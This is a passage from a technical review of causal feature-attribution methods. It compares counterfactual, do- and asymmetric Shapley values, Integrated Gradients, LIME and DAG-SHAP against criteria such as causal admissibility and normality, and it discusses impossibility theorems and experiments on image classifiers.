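Someone could accept all these findings and still deny that rarity affects how much a cause contributed. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) starts from an "egalitarian" notion of causation, in which lightning and oxygen are both simply causes of the fire. On this account, the preference for one of them arises when a speaker chooses what would be most useful to tell a listener.

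They model usefulness with a "manipulation game". The listener picks one variable to control and then faces situations as they ordinarily arise. The listener wins a point whenever changing that variable would change whether the outcome occurs. A helpful speaker knows how the causes combine and mentions the cause that will lead the listener to pick well.

In the forest, controlling the lightning would change the outcome whenever there is oxygen, which is 99 percent of the time, while controlling the oxygen would change it 1 percent of the time. The speaker should therefore name the lightning as the cause.

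When either of two causes is enough, controlling one changes the outcome only if the other is absent. Suppose it rains on 10 percent of days and the sprinkler runs on half of all days. Controlling the sprinkler changes whether the grass gets wet on the 90 percent of days without rain, while controlling the rain does so on only the half without the sprinkler. If both occur today, the speaker should name the sprinkler, the more usual cause. The model therefore predicts this reversal, which causal normality does not.

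In 2017, Icard and colleagues argued that an explanation based on conversation would predict either the same preference for abnormal causes in every causal structure or no effect at all. The later model, which Icard co-wrote, weakens this argument by providing a counterexample.

But the model predicts which cause a speaker will name, whereas the experiments asked people to rate a single cause. The payoffs don't work as ratings. In Alex's game, control over the dice has a payoff of 0.5 in all four versions, while people's ratings of an improbable event rose or fell depending on the rules.

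Listeners seem to treat the choice of cause as informative. In *Inference from explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) found that people who know how the causes combine can infer from an explanation how normal the named cause is. They also found that people who know how normal the named cause is can infer whether the outcome needed both causes or just one.

A single score that mixes effect with rarity makes such inferences harder. Suppose a worker falls ill after exposure to a solvent and would certainly have stayed well without it. If one worker in ten is exposed, the solvent's counterfactual Shapley value is 0.9. If nine in ten are exposed, it is 0.1. The solvent was necessary for this worker's illness in both cases, but its score falls as exposure becomes more common. A common cause that was certainly necessary can also get the same score as a rare cause that probably wasn't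 necessary.

The lower score would mislead a court deciding whether the solvent made this worker ill. The court has to compare this case with one without exposure, and causal normality gets that answer wrong. The lower score would be reasonable for someone asking why this worker fell ill when a typical colleague did not, because most colleagues were exposed too. But that question already includes a comparison with ordinary cases, so rarity affects the answer without a separate criterion. An analyst who needs to answer both questions can report the effect of removing the solvent and the frequency of exposure separately.

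### Two kinds of norm

The word "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Icard and colleagues combine the two into one notion because broken rules and improbable events shifted ratings in the same directions. They leave open how people weigh one against the other. Lee and colleagues define causal normality using only frequencies.

The two kinds of norm can conflict. In an often-used story, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. In a 2009 version by Roxborough and Cumby, professors always took pens and assistants never did. Most participants said that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. The assistant's act was the less frequent one, so counterfactual Shapley values would score it higher, even though the problem required both acts.

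We could replace the frequencies with a measure that also reflects what is permitted, but the scores would then depend on whose morals we used. Icard and colleagues cite a 2008 study of abortion and euthanasia in which people with opposing moral views reached opposing conclusions about what caused the outcome. Two analysts with the same data and causal model could likewise score the same act differently because they disagreed about whether it was wrong.

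Breaking a rule and being improbable both raise a cause's rating, but this doesn't prove that one process produces both effects. When the outcome required both causes, breaking a rule raised the average rating by 2.24 points and being improbable raised it by 1.00. The stories differed, so the gap may mean little, but some psychologists think the two effects need separate explanations. If the score leaves out moral norms, people who disagree about the rules can still agree on what it measures.

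## Must the scores add up, and do the Shapley axioms settle the matter?

The three causal criteria place almost no limits on how large a score can be. Causal admissibility concerns only which scores must be zero, and causal normality concerns only how a score changes as its cause becomes rarer. Explanatory power requires a variable's score to be nonzero if any causally admissible attribution gives that variable a nonzero score. An attribution that satisfies all three criteria still satisfies them if we double every score.

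For the refused applicant at the first bank, the counterfactual Shapley values are −1/6 for her missing job and −1/3 for her missing savings. Doubling them gives a total of −1, although replacing both facts with those of a random applicant would raise her chance of approval by only 1/2. Doubling at least keeps the ratio between the scores, as a change of units would. But cubing the scores would also pass, and her missing savings would then count eight times as much as her missing job instead of twice.

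Lee and colleagues prove that counterfactual Shapley values satisfy their three criteria, but not that they are the only scores that do. These values also add up to the joint effect of all the explanatory variables. That property is not one of the three criteria, but it sets the size of the scores. The usual argument for scores that add up relies on Shapley's axioms.

### Shapley's four axioms

The axioms concern a value function $v$ for the players in $N$. In the table, $Z$ is any group that doesn't contain the players in question.

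| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ |
| Symmetry | If $v(Z \cup \{i\}) = v(Z \cup \{j\})$ for every $Z$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$ |
| Linearity | If a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs |
| Dummy | If $v(Z \cup \{i\}) = v(Z)$ for every $Z$, then $\phi_i = 0$ |

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four axioms for every value function. With two players, the proof is short. Let $a$ be what player 1 achieves alone, $b$ what player 2 achieves alone and $c$ what they achieve together, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. We can split this value function into three simpler ones: player 1 brings $a$, player 2 brings $b$, and the pair brings the remaining $c - a - b$ only if both are present. The dummy axiom and efficiency give $a$ to player 1 and $b$ to player 2. Symmetry and efficiency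 divide the remainder equally. Linearity lets us add up the parts:

$$\phi_1 = a + \tfrac12(c - a - b).$$

The same argument works for more players. Its most debatable step is splitting equally whatever the players achieve only together, a convention that no data could confirm.

### One set of axioms, several answers

The theorem applies only once we have chosen a value function, and the axioms don't help us choose. These are the refused applicant's scores:

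| Value function | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −1/2 |
| Conditional or do | −1/8 | −3/8 |
| Counterfactual | −1/6 | −1/3 |

Each row contains the only scores that satisfy the axioms for its value function, and each row adds up to −1/2. The axioms therefore don't determine whether her job should get a score of zero. Heskes and colleagues point out that causal Shapley values keep all the desirable properties of ordinary ones, but so would Shapley values computed from any value function, even one that assigned random numbers to coalitions.

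Jung and colleagues try to close this gap by writing causation into the axioms. They scale the outcome $Y$ so that its average is zero, and they propose four conditions:

- Perfect assignment: the scores add up to the expected outcome when we set every variable to its actual value.
- Causal irrelevance: a variable gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of $Y$, whichever other variables we also set.
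- Causal symmetry: two variables get equal scores if setting one always has the same effect on that distribution as setting the other.
- Causal approximation: for every group $Z$, the scores of its members add up to roughly $\mathbb E[Y \mid do(x_Z)]$. Formally, the scores minimize

$$\sum_{Z} \omega(Z)\Big(\mathbb E[Y \mid do(x_Z)] - \sum_{i \in Z}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

for some positive weights $\omega$.

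They prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that meet these conditions. (The proof works if the minimum is over scores that already add up exactly. The printed condition omits this restriction, and without it no finite weights would produce the do-Shapley values when two variables interact.)

Jung and colleagues' axioms already contain do-expectations, so anyone who accepts the axioms has in effect chosen the value function, although Jung and colleagues stress that the axioms do not fix one in advance. If we replaced each do-expectation with an ordinary conditional expectation, a parallel argument would favor conditional Shapley values. The theorem is useful to someone who already wants to divide up average effects of interventions, but it gives Alice, who caught flu after her flu shot, no reason to want that.

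### What should the total be?

Efficiency can conflict with causal admissibility if we choose the wrong total. Alice got the flu, which counts as 1, and the average in her population is 0.82. If the scores had to add up to the difference between her outcome and the average, the shot would have to score 0.18 because it is the only explanatory variable, but causal admissibility requires its score to be zero.

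Counterfactual Shapley values avoid this conflict because the joint effect they divide up is zero in Alice's case. The 0.18 comes from background factors that aren't on the list. When we explain a model's output and list all its inputs, the joint effect equals the output minus the average.

Even when the total is right, efficiency can conflict with explanatory power. Suppose a model's output rises in proportion to savings, its only input, and an applicant has average savings. The applicant's output equals the average output, so under efficiency the score for savings must be zero, even though different savings would have changed the output.

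Lee and colleagues describe another case, in which opposite effects cancel. Suppose, for example, that a drug raises blood pressure by 1 unit directly and lowers it by 2 through a hormone. If we undo the drug's dose first, the hormone responds too, and the drug's contribution is −1. If we reset the hormone first, the drug's contribution is +1, so the average over the two orders is zero.

For this reason, they claim only that counterfactual Shapley values have a weak form of explanatory power, which allows exceptions that depend on an exact coincidence. A single score that adds up can't satisfy the strict form.

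### The axioms for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defended Integrated Gradients with axioms similar to Shapley's. Completeness corresponds to efficiency and requires the scores to add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. Linearity and the dummy rule also have close counterparts. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two models that always give the same output, even if their code differs.

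Sundararajan and colleagues' symmetry condition concerns two features that can be swapped without ever changing the function's output. Such features must get equal scores if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The researchers argued that, among methods that add up a model's sensitivities along a path from baseline to input, only Integrated Gradients meets this condition.

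Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac13, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac23 .$$

If we compute Shapley values by leaving features outside the coalition at their baseline values, neither feature changes the output alone, so each gets 1/2. Shapley's symmetry axiom applies because the calculation uses only the values 0 and 1, and squaring changes neither of them. Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between, where the two features behave differently. The choice between the two methods depends on whether those intermediate inputs are meaningful to the person asking.

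### Should a cause share credit with its effects?

Suppose the first of two dominoes falls in half of all trials. Whenever it falls, it knocks over the second, which otherwise stays up and which rings a bell when it falls. For a trial in which the bell rang, conditional, do- and counterfactual Shapley values all give each domino 1/4, because toppling either one is enough to ring the bell.

Causal symmetry requires this equal split. Jung and colleagues use a similar chain to criticize "intrinsic causal contribution", a method from Janzing and others that credits a variable only for what it adds to the influence of its own causes. That method would give the second domino no credit.

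Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, take the opposite side. They argue that if one feature completely determines another, we may want to give all the credit to the cause. They keep efficiency, linearity and the dummy rule but drop symmetry, so some orders of arrival can count more than others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\big[v(\pi_{<i} \cup \{i\}) - v(\pi_{<i})\big].$$

The weights $w(\pi)$ are not negative and add up to 1, and each choice of weights gives a different attribution. (The three remaining axioms also permit some negative weights. Ruling those out takes another condition, such as a ban on negative scores for variables that never lower a coalition's value.)

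"Distal" weights allow only orders in which causes come before their effects, so the first domino gets 1/2 and the second gets 0. "Proximate" weights reverse the order, so the second domino gets all the credit.

Frye and colleagues tested distal weights on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equal to about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. The two values differ because sex helps predict later features that the model uses, such as occupation and working hours.

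The reverse order suits a different question. Suppose a college accepts that men and women apply to different departments, some more competitive than others, but wants to know whether gender affects admission in any other way. Putting department before gender gives gender credit only for the influence that department doesn't account for.

In both uses, the order is part of the question. The first domino gets the credit if we want to know where the bell's ringing came from, but both get equal credit if we want to know which dominoes we could have used to ring it. A causal order doesn't remove misleading correlations, though. Shark attacks and ice cream sales don't cause each other, so no causal order applies to them, and shark attacks keep their conditional score of 1/4.

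### Giving credit to the arrows

Another way to avoid choosing between causes and effects is to score the links between them. Shapley Flow, which Wang, Wiens and Lundberg introduced in 2021, assigns credit to the arrows of a causal diagram. If a cut separates the original causes from the outcome, the credits on the arrows it crosses add up to the full change. In the domino example, the arrow from the first domino to the second and the arrow from the second to the bell each get 1/2. This describes the chain well, but adding the two dominoes' outgoing credits gives 1, twice the change we wanted to explain.

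*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, which scores features in causal diagrams without loops and aims to satisfy four demands. Causality requires scores to reflect the effects of interventions rather than correlations. Efficiency, as usual, requires the scores to add up. Externality requires a cause to share credit for what it and its effects achieve together, which a strict causes-first order prevents. Exogeneity requires a feature to get credit only for its own influence, not for what it inherits from its causes. They argue that Shapley Flow fails exogeneity because it treats features in the middle of the diagram as only passing on the influence of their causes. An analyst could repair this by adding each feature's own background factor to the diagram.

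DAG-SHAP treats the arrows as the players. Fixing an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ changes only the value that $X_2$ receives from $X_1$. Arrows into a feature must come before arrows out of it, and a feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

In their example, $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise that is also uniform between 0 and 1, and $Y = \max(X_1, X_2)$. The input is $(1, 2)$, and the output starts from 0. Three orders are possible, with these contributions:

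| Order of arrows | $X_1 \to X_2$ | $X_1 \to Y$ | $X_2 \to Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \to X_2$, then $X_1 \to Y$, then $X_2 \to Y$ | 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $X_1 \to X_2$, then $X_2 \to Y$, then $X_1 \to Y$ | 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $X_1 \to Y$, then $X_1 \to X_2$, then $X_2 \to Y$ | 1/3 | 7/6 | 1/2 |

(The paper has 1/4 and 5/4 in the last row instead of 1/3 and 7/6, which doesn't affect the totals.) $X_1$ gets 3/2 and $X_2$ gets 1/2. Symmetric do-Shapley values would give $X_1$ 3/4 and $X_2$ 5/4. Sun and colleagues consider the symmetric values misleading because $X_2$ gets credit for the part of its value that came from $X_1$.

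The example is weaker evidence for DAG-SHAP than it seems. The paper's stated baseline is the average prediction, which here is 1, not 0. Starting from 1, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 1/2, so $X_1$ no longer gets a larger attribution. An asymmetric Shapley value with $X_1$ first also matches DAG-SHAP from either starting point, so the example doesn't show what externality adds.

Suppose the output is 1 only when two rare features are both present, and the first very slightly raises the chance of the second. For a case with both, causes-first asymmetric values give almost all the credit to the second feature, while DAG-SHAP gives about 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to the second. If we delete the weak arrow, both methods give each feature about 1/2, so a negligible causal link shifts each score by about 1/6 under DAG-SHAP and about 1/2 under asymmetric values. This sensitivity is a serious drawback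 because analysts will often be unsure whether such a link exists.

DAG-SHAP's causality requirement is also weaker than causal admissibility. For the approved applicant who saved without a job, fixing the arrow from job to savings lowers the approval rate from 50 to 25 percent, so DAG-SHAP gives her job −1/4 instead of zero. This problem is separate from the dispute over symmetry, because counterfactual Shapley values stay causally admissible under any weighting of the orders. A person could therefore accept the zero rule and take either side in the dominoes example.

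### Can a sum describe an interaction?

Kumar and colleagues object to additive scores more generally. A sum can misrepresent a model whose features interact, and people can't easily work out from the scores what would change the output.

For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where the features are independent and have mean zero. For the input $(10, 0.1)$ the output is 1, and each feature's marginal Shapley value is 1/2. The scores are equal even though raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would increase it by only 1 percent.

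One reply is that an attribution has to assign joint effects to individual features. Sun and colleagues describe a person whose body-mass index is 5 units higher than a comparison person's and who sleeps two hours less. On average, each unit adds 1 percentage point to the predicted risk of a heart attack and each lost hour adds 2, for a total of 9 points. But the model predicts an increase of 11 because the two factors reinforce each other. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attribution might assign 6.5 points to body-mass index and 4.5 to sleep.

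But if the separate effects for this person are 5 and 4 points, Shapley's formula splits the extra 2 points equally and gives 6 and 5. Both divisions add up to 11, and nothing about the person's heart favors one over the other. The reply explains why someone might want a division, but not why we should treat it as a fact about the person.

Causal approximation suggests a more modest defense of additive scores, that they are the closest simple summary of a complicated set of effects and can be useful despite what they omit. In the forest where lightning and dryness each had probability 1/2, each cause scores 3/8, less than the effect of 1/2 from removing either one alone. An analyst can report these removal effects beside the scores. Lee and colleagues' extended score would show that a variable's contributions differ, but not which other variable is responsible.

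### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a result about using scores to predict a model's behavior. It considers a user who sees only the scores for one case and wants to know how small changes in a feature would affect the output, such as whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same.

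The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function and baseline. This is a narrower meaning of "linear" than in Shapley's axiom. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

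A model that uses only savings shows why these methods fail. Completeness forces the score for savings to equal this applicant's output minus the average output. We can change the model near the applicant's level of savings so that slightly higher savings lower the output instead of raising it. If we keep the output at that exact level the same and adjust the model elsewhere to preserve the average, the score doesn't change, so the user can't tell the two models apart from the score.

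In general, if a test uses such scores to distinguish two kinds of behavior, its worst-case success rates for the two kinds can't add up to more than 1, which random guessing achieves. The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the small range of interest, and that the class of models is flexible enough to bend in this way. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

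These are worst cases, and a real model might behave better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for randomly chosen polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival, but near-zero scores don't justify that conclusion.

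The theorem concerns efficiency and linearity and is compatible with causal admissibility. Causal admissibility requires that a feature with no effect get a zero score, but the clinical researchers inferred from a zero score that the feature had no effect. Their inference would need the strict form of explanatory power, which can't be satisfied by giving each feature a single score if the scores must add up.

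This difficulty remains even when we know everything about the model, so causal knowledge does not remove it. When a model's inputs don't cause one another, do-Shapley and counterfactual Shapley values equal marginal ones, so the theorem applies to them too. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on inputs altered to suit that question. For an outcome in the world, the equivalent is to estimate the effect of one specified change instead of an average over many changes.

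*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related impossibility result for much simpler models, in which a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. Giving the dominoes a group score of 1/2 would avoid the dispute over how to divide the credit, but we would learn nothing about either domino on its own.

### Rankings that change with retraining

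*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of features by their overall importance to a model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the scores of the particular model, a stable ranking stays the same if we retrain the model, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether the scores add up.

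Their key assumption, which they call the Rashomon property, is that training can produce one model that relies more on the first of two correlated features and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other. A stable ranking places the same one higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. They checked this short proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

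How widely the theorem applies therefore depends on how often its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever training involves chance and treats the correlated features alike. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had unstable rankings. When they varied only the random seed on breast cancer data, keeping the test cases fixed, 102 of 435 feature pairs were unstable.

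(They describe the theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both, so that can't be right. The theorem limits what we can infer from methods that have both.)

How much instability matters depends on what is being explained. If a model refused an applicant, the reasons for the refusal come from that model, and they remain true even if a retrained model would rely on something else. Instability is more of a concern for a researcher who wants to learn about borrowers in general, because the ranking may reflect only the random seed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more models and reporting features as tied when their averages don't clearly differ. This makes the results more stable but gives up completeness.

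Causal knowledge helps only in some cases. Causal scores are provably unstable too if two correlated features have equal effects and equivalent positions in the causal diagram. If the effects differ enough, the ranking can become stable, but experimental results conflict on how large the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9, rankings in one experiment still flipped 40 percent of the time when the effects differed by 0.5, while rankings in another stopped flipping once the difference reached 0.2. Both experiments used standard SHAP software, whose "interventional" setting doesn't use a causal diagram.

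The two banks' models, which retraining could plausibly switch between, show what a causal diagram can add when one feature causes the other. The refused applicant's do-Shapley values rank her savings above her job at the first bank and her job above her savings at the second, so knowing that jobs lead to savings doesn't prevent the ranking from flipping. Causes-first asymmetric values give −1/4 to each at the first bank, and −1/2 to her job and 0 to her savings at the second, so her savings never rank above her job. If savings were almost a copy of employment, her job would get nearly all the credit under either model, and the assumption behind the theorem would fail. The ranking would then be stable, but it would no longer show which answer the software uses.

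For outcomes in the world, experiments can help more than a new scoring rule. Caraker and colleagues calculate how many observations it takes to tell which of two correlated features has the larger effect. The number is proportional to $1/(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation that remains after the intervention. An experiment that leaves a correlation of 0.9 needs about 100 times as many observations as one that changes one feature without moving the other.

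## How do the methods in common use fare?

Lee and colleagues rate seven groups of methods against their three criteria and find that only their own counterfactual Shapley values meet all three. Several of their other ratings conflict with the definitions or with examples in the same report.

The table gives their ratings for causal admissibility, explanatory power and causal normality, in that order, followed by the corrected ratings. "Software only" means a method passes when we explain a model's output through inputs we can set separately, but not when we explain an outcome in the world or when features cause one another. For explanatory power, the table uses the weak form, which allows zeros that depend on an exact coincidence.

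| Method | Lee and colleagues | Admissibility | Explanatory power | Normality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | yes, no, no | Software only | No: zero for any input at its baseline value | No: frequencies don't enter the formula |
| LIME | yes, no, no | Software only, if the artificial inputs vary independently | Software only | No: a slope doesn't depend on how common the input is |
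| Conditional Shapley | no, yes, yes | No: shark attacks get credit for profits | Yes | No: can move the wrong way |
| Marginal Shapley | no, yes, yes | Software only | Software only | Software only |
| do-Shapley | no, yes, yes | Software only | Yes | Software only |
| Probability of necessity | yes, no, no | Yes, if it uses all the facts | No: misses overdetermined causes | No: ignores how common the cause is |
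| Probability of sufficiency; of necessity and sufficiency | yes, no, no | No: Alice's sleep gets credit | No: misses preventers | No: ignores how common the cause is |
| Actual causation | yes, yes, no | Yes | No: excludes causes that were never active | No: answers are only yes or no |
| Counterfactual Shapley | yes, yes, yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the causes occur independently |

(Lee and colleagues put an unexplained asterisk on the passes of the older Shapley values.)

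### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Integrated Gradients adds up a function's slopes. If the function doesn't depend on an input, the slope for that input is zero everywhere, and so is the score. The method is therefore admissible for software, but not for outcomes in the world. For the parcel with 10 kg of goods in a 7 kg box, Integrated Gradients gives the box a score of −2 if the baseline is an average parcel. That score correctly describes the model's subtraction, but a different box wouldn't change the weight of the goods.

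The method fails on explanatory power because it also multiplies each slope by the distance between the input and its baseline value. With an all-black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even in a model that recognizes the letter O by its dark center.

Lee and colleagues rate LIME inconsistently. They list it as admissible in their table, but in discussing the exam example they write that it gives Alice's sleep a nonzero score, which admissibility forbids. Either can happen, depending on how the analyst runs LIME. Alice's result in the class is just her exam score, so if sleep and exam scores vary independently among the artificial students, LIME gives sleep a score of zero.

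If they are correlated, as among real students, the answer depends on LIME's ridge penalty, which shrinks large coefficients and tends to spread weight over correlated features. With no penalty, sleep gets 0 and the exam score gets 1. With a penalty as large as each feature's variance, and with all artificial students counting equally, sleep gets 2/15 and the exam score gets 7/15. (Lee and colleagues add that ordinary linear regression gives sleep a nonzero coefficient. This is true only if the regression leaves out the exam score.)

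LIME deserves slightly more credit for explanatory power than it received. If LIME generates enough artificial inputs, a feature that can affect a program's output gets a coefficient of exactly zero only by coincidence. The coefficient may still be too small to notice if the effect appears only far from the case being explained. Outside software, both methods miss causes that act through other features. At the first bank, for example, both give an applicant's job a score of zero because the model uses only savings.

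### The older Shapley values

"SHAP" can mean the conditional or the marginal version, and the two get different verdicts. Lee and colleagues put conditional values in one row and marginal values in another, together with do-Shapley values. They find that both groups fail admissibility.

For software whose inputs occur independently, marginal values equal counterfactual Shapley values, so they pass all three criteria. They fail the explanatory power criterion for causally linked features because they always give the job at the first bank a score of zero. Do-Shapley values equal marginal values when no input causes another, so they pass for software too. They fail for Alice's flu shot and her sleep because they average over people whose cases don't match the facts.

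That averaging also violates causal normality. In the altered flu population, where the shot made Alice ill, one person in ten gets the shot and the do-Shapley value is −0.81. If one person in a hundred got it, the value would be $0.99 \times (0.01 - 0.91) \approx -0.89$. Alice's shot raised her outcome, so its value should be higher when the shot is rarer. The do-Shapley value falls instead because it reflects the average effect, which is protective. The conditional value is the same in this example.

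Conditional values can fail in this way even for software. Let $f = x_1 + 3x_2$, and suppose $x_2$ is 1 in 10 percent of cases with $x_1 = 1$ and in 90 percent of cases with $x_1 = 0$. For an input with both features equal to 1, $x_1$ always adds 1 to the output, but its conditional value falls from 0.10 to −0.14 if the share of cases with $x_1 = 1$ drops from 50 to 10 percent.

### Necessity, sufficiency and actual causes

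Lee and colleagues give a single rating to three of Pearl's measures. The probability of necessity applies to cases with both the cause and the outcome, and the probability of sufficiency to cases with neither. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of the whole population for whom the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it.

For Alice's sleep, these are 0, 2/3 and 1/4. The last figure is the share of students with poor habits whose exam result depends on sleep. Alice's result doesn't depend on hers, so only the probability of necessity, which is 0, satisfies the zero rule.

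The probability of necessity misses overdetermined causes, though. The rain's probability of necessity is zero on a day when the sprinkler also ran. Calculating it from only the rain and the wet grass gives 1/2, but only because that ignores the sprinkler being on.

The other two measures, the probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity and sufficiency, count only causes that bring about an outcome. Suppose lightning can start a forest fire only in dry weather, and an arsonist starts one in the rain. Without the arsonist, the rain could have prevented a fire, so an admissible attribution may give the rain a negative score. Both measures give it zero.

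Theories of actual causation are admissible. Lee and colleagues also judge that they meet the criterion of explanatory power, but the better these theories are at excluding inactive causes, the less they deserve that judgment. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that checks credit only for men and refuses a woman with bad credit. Under actual causation, her gender caused the refusal and her credit did not, because the bank never checked it.

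Causal admissibility allows a nonzero score for her credit, because her credit would matter if she were a man. If half of applicants were men and half, independently, had good credit, her gender and her credit would each have a counterfactual Shapley value of −1/8. Explanatory power would then require a nonzero score for her credit, so actual causation, which gives it zero, fails that criterion. This seems to count against explanatory power at least as much as against actual causation, since it is sensible to ignore a credit record that the bank never opened.

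### A condition on the winner

Counterfactual Shapley values still pass three criteria, but they pass normality only under a condition. In their proof, Lee and colleagues infer that if a cause is rarer, whole comparison cases without it are more probable. This inference can fail when causes are correlated.

If it rains on half of all days and the sprinkler independently runs on half, rain scores 1/8 on a day with both. Suppose instead that it rains on 40 percent of days, and a timer set from the weather forecast runs the sprinkler on half of all days, mostly dry ones, so that only 15 percent of days have neither. Rain's score on a day with both then falls to $\tfrac12 \times 0.15 = 0.075$, even though rain is less common and stopping it would have the same effect as before.

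### Colored digits

Lee and colleagues' largest experiments compare conditional, do- and counterfactual Shapley values. They don't include LIME or Integrated Gradients.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues first checked that the standard and grayscale digit classifiers described earlier behave differently. On 60,000 generated pictures, the standard classifier was right every time and the grayscale one 99.4 percent of the time. When they shifted every hue halfway around the color wheel, the standard classifier's accuracy fell to 18.1 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The grayscale classifier stayed at 99.4 percent.

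As described earlier, do-Shapley values revealed this difference and conditional ones didn't. Counterfactual Shapley values revealed it too.

Do-Shapley and counterfactual values performed differently only on pictures of the digit 0. In this dataset, lower digits are paler, and 0s are completely white. Changing the hue of a white digit has no effect, even if the digit is changed too, because an unobserved background factor sets how pale the picture is, and a 7 drawn in its place would also be white. Causal admissibility therefore requires a score of zero for hue on these pictures, even with the standard classifier. The do-Shapley value was not zero, because hue matters for other digits. The counterfactual method gave a range instead of a single number, and the range always included zero.

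This supports the theory, but less strongly than an exact zero would, because a very wide range would include zero whether or not there was an effect. Anyone who only wanted to know whether a classifier relied on hue could already tell from the accuracy test, without any attribution.

### Smiling faces

The other experiment uses CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. Two classifiers predict whether a person's mouth is open. In the causal model that Lee and colleagues wrote for this test, half of people smile. Smiling causes 90 percent of people to open their mouths, which they otherwise keep closed. Another 5 percent always have their mouths open, and the remaining 5 percent always have them closed.

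They trained a standard classifier on data in which smiling and open mouths go together, and a "robust" one on data reweighted to make the two independent. Then they asked how much a smile contributed to each classifier's output. (The main text describes the classifiers as small convolutional networks, while the appendix calls them diffusion-based.)

Their main example is a picture of the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. Under the causal model, his mouth would be closed whether or not he smiled. If the robust classifier uses only the mouth, his smile should therefore get a score of zero.

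We can work out what each method would say about a perfect mouth detector. Half of all mouths are open, but 95 percent of smiling people's are. The do-Shapley value of the smile is

$$\tfrac12(0.95 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = 0.225,$$

and the closed mouth gets −0.725. The conditional values are the same. Both methods thus credit the smile with pushing the prediction toward an open mouth, as it would for most people. The counterfactual values are 0 for the smile and −0.5 for the closed mouth.

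The measured scores followed this pattern. Conditional and do-Shapley values for the smile were positive with both classifiers. The counterfactual value was positive with the standard classifier and indistinguishable from zero with the robust one.

To see whether this held more widely, Lee and colleagues took 20 pictures for each of the four combinations of smiling or not smiling with an open or closed mouth. They used a two-sided test at the 5 percent level to classify each score for smiling as positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. For pictures where only one of the two features was present, the signs of the counterfactual values differed between the classifiers ($p < 0.001$), while the signs of the other two kinds of score generally didn't differ.

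The test counts a score as zero if the estimate is too noisy to rule zero out, so a less precise method can more easily produce the expected zeros. A better test would have checked whether each score fell within a preset margin around zero.

The expected zeros also depend on the assumption that the robust classifier ignores smiles. Reweighting the data removes one incentive to use smiles but doesn't guarantee that the network ignores them. Lee and colleagues could have checked by changing only the smile in a picture and seeing whether the output changed.

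### Three small models

Lee and colleagues also tried the three methods on small artificial models (they mention four models but describe only three). In each model, the variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ are all 1, $Y$ copies $X_2$, and the question is how much $X_1$ contributed.

One model is a variant of the shark-attack example in which ice cream sales can also be high for a reason other than hot weather. The conditional score for shark attacks is $\tfrac12(1 - \tfrac34) = \tfrac18$, while the do-Shapley and counterfactual values are 0. Another is the exam example in different notation, with the same scores.

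The remaining model should show that a population average can have the wrong sign. $X_1$ helps some units and harms others. In this case, $Y$ is already at its maximum, so $X_1$ can't have lowered it. Lee and colleagues report that the conditional and do-Shapley values for $X_1$ are negative, while its counterfactual Shapley value is positive.

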